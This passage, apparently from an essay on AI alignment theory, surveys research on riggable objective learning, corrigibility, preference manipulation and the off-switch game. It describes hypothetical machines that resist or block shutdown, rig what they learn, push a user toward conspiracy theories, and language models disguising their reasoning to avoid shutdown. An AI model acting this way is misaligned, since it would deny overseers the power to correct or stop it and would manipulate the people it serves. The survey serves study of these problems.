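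If the correct objective is fixed, a certain sacrifice is always a fault, because the agent does worse whichever objective is correct. Doing worse in expectation by overall credences is not a fault in itself, because the agent may have to do so to find out which objective to pursue.

The comment with the heroin example suggests a remedy. A machine could choose each action by its current estimate of the objective, and update that estimate only after seeing the result. If it began with equal credence in the two objectives, giving heroin would score (5 − 1)/2 = 2 and asking would score (7 + 1)/2 = 4, so it would ask. Because this rule applies the same weights to both options, it always respects dominance by overall credences. That can be a drawback, because the rule ignores how an answer would change the weights. The robot would give asking its owner a score of −0.5 and would do nothing instead.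 A reply in the same discussion adds that the estimate still depends on the machine's earlier actions.

### What happened in the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's problem in a simulated four-by-three grid. The machine starts with money above it and a stethoscope below. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away on the other side. Reaching the money earns 10 on R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 on R_D, and every step subtracts 0.1 from both. The machine adopts the answer of the first parent it meets. If it meets neither, it keeps equal credence in the two objectives.

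The paper compares this ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose objective is whatever the mother would say if the machine went straight to her. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will lead to. The experimenters ran each setup 1,000 times and treated the mother's answer as the correct objective when measuring true performance.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's plan | Value on the objective it learns | Value on the correct objective | Counterfactual agent's value |
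|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then get the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Get the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Ask the father, then obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, equally likely to be either | Ask the father, then obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the ordinary agent already knows what its mother will say, but its learning rule assigns R_B probability 1 only after it hears her. It therefore goes to her first and reaches the money in five steps instead of one. Going straight to the money would score 0.4 more on both objectives, so this is a certain sacrifice, like the one in the child's example.

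In the second, the agent avoids asking although it knows the answer. Until it asks, it gives R_B half the weight, so collecting the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking either parent would leave it with R_D alone, on which it can earn less than 1. So it collects the money, which is worth nothing on the correct objective, and loses 0.1 for the step.

The third setup is unriggable, so the agent cannot favour either career. It asks its father because he is closer, and expects to earn either 9.7 or 0.7 after three steps, an average of 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then earns −0.3 on the correct objective. Its true average is therefore 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45.

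These runs illustrate the theory more than they test it, because the best plans follow from the rules of the grid. The gap in the third setup also depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer had been the standard, the ordinary agent would have earned the full 5.2. The first two failures don't depend on that choice, because the agent wastes steps on both objectives in the first setup and the parents agree in the second.

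### Learning what would have happened

The counterfactual agent is one example of a general way to stop an agent from influencing the objective it learns, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an envelope. If we tell a machine to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its objective. If we tell it to use whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can put its own reward function in the envelope. But if we tell it to use what the envelope would have contained in an hour had we never switched it on, changing the contents does not change its objective.

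To apply the repair to any learning process, we choose a default policy d and set

P(i | μ) = Σ_h P(h | d, μ) P(i | h).

In each environment, the objective is the one the agent would have learned by following d. This depends only on the environment, whatever the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The agent can still gather evidence about what it would have learned, and can skip a question when it already knows the answer.

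But the designers have to choose the default, and different defaults can lead to different objectives. In the gridworld, a default of visiting the father would have made his answer correct. The machine also has to work out what would happen in a situation that never occurs. Armstrong and colleagues add that the designers must define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which may be as hard as the original problem. An uninfluenceable process can also still produce a bad objective. A robot that is certain from the start that it should maximise its owner's smiles can't rig its learning process, but it may have a reason to drug its owner.

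The paper also describes an algebraic repair that adds correction terms to the objectives so that no action can change their average. This makes the process unriggable but can produce strange objectives. In one example, a machine that starts with two candidate objectives, R and R′, can end up maximising 3/2 R − 1/2 R′. It would then try to lower the score on R′, even though both objectives were meant to describe something worth having.

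Both repairs have another limit. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the machine can influence those people. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore make many decisions before the machine starts running, when they are most likely to make mistakes.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) has the opposite priority, which is to keep the machine open to correction. In its example, a machine heading for a target has to cross a square where people may ask it to shut down. If the machine's only objective is to reach the target, it will ignore the request. If its designers forbid it to ignore requests, it will make a detour to press a button that blocks them. If they reward it for shutting down, it will go back and forth until someone asks it to.

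Hudson first gives the machine a free way to refuse any change to its goal. Each action then earns the reward

Q(action, refusing changes) + δ if the machine accepts changes.

Q is the machine's prediction of how well the action would serve its original goal if it refused all changes, and δ is a small bonus. The machine maximises this reward one step at a time. Pressing the button is a waste, because Q is already calculated as if no change will get through. Provoking a request earns nothing extra, because the bonus is the same whether or not a request comes. The best plan is to go straight to the target and accept any request on the way. Hudson proves that if the goal does not include its own survival, and the same action has the same effects whichever goal the machine has, the machine gives up no performance before the first request arrives.

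The content of a change also has no effect on this reward, so the machine has no reason to steer people towards an easier objective. However, apart from accepting changes, the new goal favours the same actions as the original one. If the original goal gave the machine no reason to find out what people want, the new one will not either. Hudson also notes that the method does not discourage the machine from blocking changes in ways that have no disadvantage for it, so designers should make sure that tampering has some disadvantage. The method produced the intended behaviour in gridworld experiments. When Hudson applied it to language models through their prompts, they were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

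### When there is no fixed objective to learn

So far, determining an objective has been a fault because there was an independent fact about which objective was correct, but sometimes there may be no such fact. If asking her mother really would turn the child into someone for whom banking is the right career, she would not be mistaken to judge the result by R_B. She might reasonably prefer 9 as a banker to 1 as a doctor, even though asking her father is better on each objective separately. She would then need to compare levels across the two objectives, because each option comes with its own standard.

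*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies machines that can change the preferences of the people they serve. In one example, a machine can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A machine that evaluates each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

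Fixing the objective at the start would make it uninfluenceable, like the sealed envelope, but Carroll and colleagues show that this can also go wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, it will steer him back to conspiracy theories whenever he changes his mind. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A machine that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses 10 points per step by his later preferences. Using the preferences people would have had without the machine, much as the counterfactual repair does, doesn't help Derek, and it prevents the machine from helping people improve on those preferences.

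Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a dominance test. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

E_i(π) ≥ E_i(inaction) for every reward function i that the person could come to have.

Here E_i is the expected total score when reward function i is applied to everything that happens. The machine should choose a passing policy that no other passing policy can beat on one reward function without doing worse on another. This allows the machine to influence a person only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as if the machine had done nothing.

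The test doesn't require comparing units or levels, but it often leaves the machine with nothing to do. Bob's original preferences rule out every conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and all of them either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious.

The caution is easier to justify for versions of a person than for rival hypotheses about one person's fixed wishes. Bob before and after his conversion may both deserve consideration, but an incorrect hypothesis does not. Applying the same test to the robot with the switch would rule out asking the owner, because asking has an expected score of −0.5 on each objective and doing nothing scores 0. The robot should use conditional expected scores instead, but this requires a single correct reward function.

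Carroll and colleagues also find that the mathematics alone does not show whether an influence is legitimate. They can keep the mathematical structure of Bob's example and change the story so that the influence seems welcome, just as the same chess problem can describe a machine that deliberately loses a game or one that helps the right side win. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat preferences as layered processes that people construct through experience, including experience with AI, rather than as a single objective to be satisfied. On that view, a machine that talks to someone about what they want will often reveal and shape their preferences at the same time.

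## Is deferring to a human a dominant choice for an agent unsure of its objective?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the best-known argument that a machine unsure what people want should ask before it acts. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act straight away, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either permit it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human.

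A rational human permits the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. Suppose the robot has credence 0.7 in an objective R1, under which the action is worth 4, and 0.3 in an objective R2, under which it is worth −6.

| Option | Score on R1 | Score on R2 | Expected score |
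|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |

Deferring scores the same as acting under R1 and higher under R2. Compared with switching off, it scores higher under R1 and the same under R2. It therefore has the weaker form of ex post dominance over both. The robot can work this out without comparing scores across objectives, because it only needs to know whether acting scores above or below switching off under each objective. If it could not defer, it would have to decide how 4 points under R1 compare with 6 points under R2.

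Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly best whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it considers one much more likely. The argument works only if the human's answer depends on which objective is correct. Deferring to a random device that permits the action with probability 0.7 would be worth 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7, less than the 1.0 expected from acting. This is why the paper distinguishes a human pressing the switch from lightning striking it. The robot must also be unable to influence the answer, a condition that riggable learning processes violate.

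### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deferring has a conditional expected score of 4(1 − e) on R1 and −6e on R2, so its overall expected score is

0.7 × 4(1 − e) − 0.3 × 6e = 2.8 − 4.6e.

This beats acting as long as e is below 1.8/4.6, or about 0.39. But if e is positive, deferring no longer dominates ex post, because the human might refuse an action worth 4. It also loses conditional ex ante dominance, since acting scores higher than deferring on R1 and switching off scores higher than deferring on R2. The robot therefore needs to compare the objectives. If a point on R1 is worth ten points on R2, it should defer only when e is below about 0.06.

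The more confident a robot is that it should act, the less human error it tolerates before it prefers to act without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, who may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. Rob should book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, which might happen because the line is noisy or because she is lying or deceiving herself. However small the chance of a misleading answer, a sufficiently confident agent will prefer to act.

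Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They also study a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

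Some apparent mistakes may come from forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare. They may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that a robot will then take them to be less than fully rational. The paper recommends letting people leave such options unranked. It also proves that a robot will stay under the supervision of a human of limited rationality only if the robot explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants.

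A robot can also misread a person who makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The robot does not know which of two shapes the person wants. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows one either at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the person is simply building, it expects someone who wants the second shape to choose the side half the time. Seeing a block at the side then raises its credence in the first shape from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, the new credence is still below 1/2, so the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does at that point.

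Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that the person chose the block in order to be understood. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so a block at the side clearly means the first shape. The person can then correct the robot regardless of what it believed at the start.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A robot that defers carries out the human's answer, while one that only learns from the answer makes its own decision. In the first example, a robot that only learns will act despite a refusal if e is above 0.39. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that lack precise credences, can have reason to turn down free information, so they may not even want to hear the answer. This objection does not affect the original dominance argument. There the human is always right and the robot carries out the answer, so even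 a very cautious agent can see that deferring is at least as good in every case.

### When the correct objective is missing

Dominance covers only the objectives that the agent thinks possible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine whose programmers may have made a sign error. The human's values depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. A plan is really worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers wrote 2 + 52θ by mistake, in which case the machine thinks the plan is worth either 2 or 54.

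For the faulty machine, the plan superdominates both the safe alternative and shutting down. The machine therefore carries out the plan whatever the human says, and learning more about θ would not change its choice. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the result is −50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

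The human can do better if the machine must obey an order to shut down. The human can ask for the safe alternative and shut the machine down if it starts on the plan instead, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works only if the machine cannot avoid the situations in which the order applies. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions than the off-switch theorem does, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. People need an off switch most when their other safeguards have failed, and an error in the machine's objectives is one such failure. Hudson makes the related objection that the theorem applies only to a machine already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure.

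The same problem can arise in the original game. Suppose the action is really worth −6, but the robot considers only objectives that score it at 4 or 1. If the robot thinks there is any chance that the human will wrongly refuse, then under both objectives acting has a higher expected score than deferring. The robot will also interpret any refusal as a mistake.

### When the agent has learned all it can

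In the off-switch game, the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on an AI alignment website, considers an AI that can also learn in other ways. The AI starts with three candidate objectives, R1, R2 and R3, and begins to pursue R1. When it sees people moving to shut it down, it concludes that R1 is wrong and assigns credence 1/2 to each of R2 and R3. It believes that people know which objective is correct and will pursue it themselves once the AI is off.

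We can illustrate the argument with some numbers.

| Option | Score if R2 is correct | Score if R3 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise between R2 and R3 | 4 | 4 |
| Shut down and leave the task to people | 6 | 6 |
| Learn which objective is correct, then pursue it | 10 | 10 |

If the AI can only shut down or pursue a compromise between the two possible objectives, it should shut down. It may be more capable than people, but they will pursue the correct objective. If it can also learn which objective is correct before acting, shutting down is no longer the best option under either objective. An AI that expects to learn more later therefore has a reason to keep running now.

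If the AI's list includes the correct objective and it will learn which one that is, people should welcome this result, since they get 10 instead of 6. Arbital agrees that a reliable way of learning the correct objective would largely solve the alignment problem. The danger is that the list omits the correct objective, in which case the AI will become confident of a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips and is unsure only about which colour humanity likes best. Asking people about colours would never lead it to reconsider making paperclips.

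An agent can lose most of its reason to defer well before it has learned everything. In the first example, its tolerance for human error falls quickly as its credence in R1 rises.

| Credence in R1 | Expected score of acting | Expected score of deferring if the human never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring is still at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
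| 0.99 | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 3.990 | 3.996 | 0.15% |

Arbital explains why it is difficult for designers to keep the agent uncertain. The agent has a reason to defer only if it believes that people's behaviour depends on which objective is correct, and if it believes that, it can learn about the objective by watching them. Once it decides that it can learn nothing more, it averages over the remaining objectives. In the first example, the average is 1.0, so the robot acts.

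Exaggerating the agent's uncertainty also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much value a robot would produce for customers whose preferences it could observe only imperfectly. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to customers, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

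### When the human lacks the agent's information

The dominance argument also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases where the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has code that would delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

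| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an expected value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal plan, even though the person is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing. Always asking does not dominate, because the person would then refuse to run legacy code on version 1.0, where it is worth 3.

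Their general result covers cases where one side's information makes the other's redundant. If the assistant's observations add no information about the state beyond what the human's provide, some optimal plan has the assistant always defer. If the human's observations are redundant in this sense, some optimal plan has the assistant never defer. The result doesn't require either side to know the full state.

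Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the operating system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Operating system | Value of running type A code | Value of running type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

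If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by asking every time. The person then approves only version 2.0, and the expected value is 1. If the person can see the full number, they also approve version 1.1, which is good for type B code but bad for type A. Asking about type A code then no longer prevents the loss of 2, so the assistant should run it without asking. The expected value rises to 4/3, although the assistant defers less often. Garber and colleagues also find that letting the assistant send more messages can make it defer less. If it can report everything it has observed, however, some optimal plan has it always defer.

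An agent's decision to ask can itself convey information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that can either take an item from a high shelf or first ask its operator. Taking the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot can see whether the shelf is damaged, but the operator can't, and she assigns damage a probability of 0.3. She therefore expects taking the item to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would agree to it even if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot takes the item without asking, and the damaged shelf collapses.

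If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, she will stop it when it asks. Tong calculates that this policy is worth 96 more on average than never asking, after allowing for the cost of asking and the robot's uncertainty about the operator's values. Deferring helps here only because the operator learns from the request that the shelf is damaged.

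### Other grounds for deference

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a shutdown request is evidence. A human who asks a machine to stop has probably seen a serious danger, so a machine that cares about human welfare should expect worse results from continuing. In the first example, if the human errs 10% of the time, the human's refusal raises the robot's credence in R2 from 0.3 to 0.79, and the expected score of acting falls from 1.0 to about −3.9. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects machines to resist such requests must explain why the machines would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. A missing objective is one possible explanation, since the machine with the sign error understands the order to shut down but has no objective under which it should obey.

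Other proposals do not depend on what the machine learns from the request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* would give shutdown instructions lexical priority, so no gain on the machine's task could justify disobeying them. Like other strict priority orderings, this violates Continuity. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate utilities is enough to guarantee that a machine accepts correction in an adaptation of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach does not require the machine to be uncertain about people's preferences.

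A machine of this kind defers however confident it is and however often the human errs, so it also obeys mistaken instructions, including the toddler's. If the rule requires it to ask before every action, it also loses some of the value of its own information, as the assistant would in the file example.

Another approach is to make the machine neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in simulated grids without favouring longer or shorter games. In one case, a game lasts two steps unless the agent extends it to five. A fully neutral agent makes both lengths equally likely, even if the longer game offers far more coins, and collects as many as it can in the time it gets.

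Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. As with the student who sees no reason to revise, the choice affects which case arises, and the neutral agent ignores the fact that it can choose how long the game lasts. This is a poor way to collect coins, but the designers want the agent to behave this way because an agent that valued a longer game would have a reason to resist being shut down. Thorstad argues that whether this safety is worth the lost performance depends on how strongly machines would otherwise resist.
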